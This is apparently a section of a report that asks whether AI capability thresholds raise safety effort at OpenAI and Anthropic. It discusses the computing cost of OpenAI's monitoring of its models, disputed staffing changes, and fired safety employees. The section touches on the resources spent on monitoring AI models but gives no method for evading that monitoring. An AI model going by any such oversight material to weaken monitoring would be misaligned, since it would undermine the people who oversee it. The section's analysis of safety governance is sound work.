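### Measuring safety effort

The most direct test of whether a threshold increases safety work would be to compare safety staff, computing power and publications before and after a model reaches it. No such figures have come to light for Anthropic or OpenAI, so the case that thresholds have helped or hindered safety work rests on people's statements and on the order of events and decisions.

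The best available figure for the resources used is for OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The increase applies only to that monitored use, though some news reports make it sound like a fifth of all the company's computing. If the monitored work were half of everything OpenAI's models did, monitoring would add about 10% to the computing used to run models, and a smaller percentage to the total including training. The figure also does not show how much OpenAI spent on monitoring before the incident.

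Evidence about staff is sparse and disputed. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk now reported to Jain. Even if the report was right, the team's members may have continued their work in other teams.

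In the autumn OpenAI also fired three safety and alignment employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They said the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now more afraid to speak. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it agreed with their safety recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees need to feel safe writing dissenting reports for those reports to be useful.

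Monthly staff and computing figures from OpenAI would help, though they could not fully separate the effect of the Astra finding from the effect of a break-in three weeks earlier. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 would be a better test, because the company acted when it could no longer argue that the risk was low, not in response to an attack. Figures from the year before and the year after May 2025 could show whether safety work grew or staff just moved from other safety projects to the filters.
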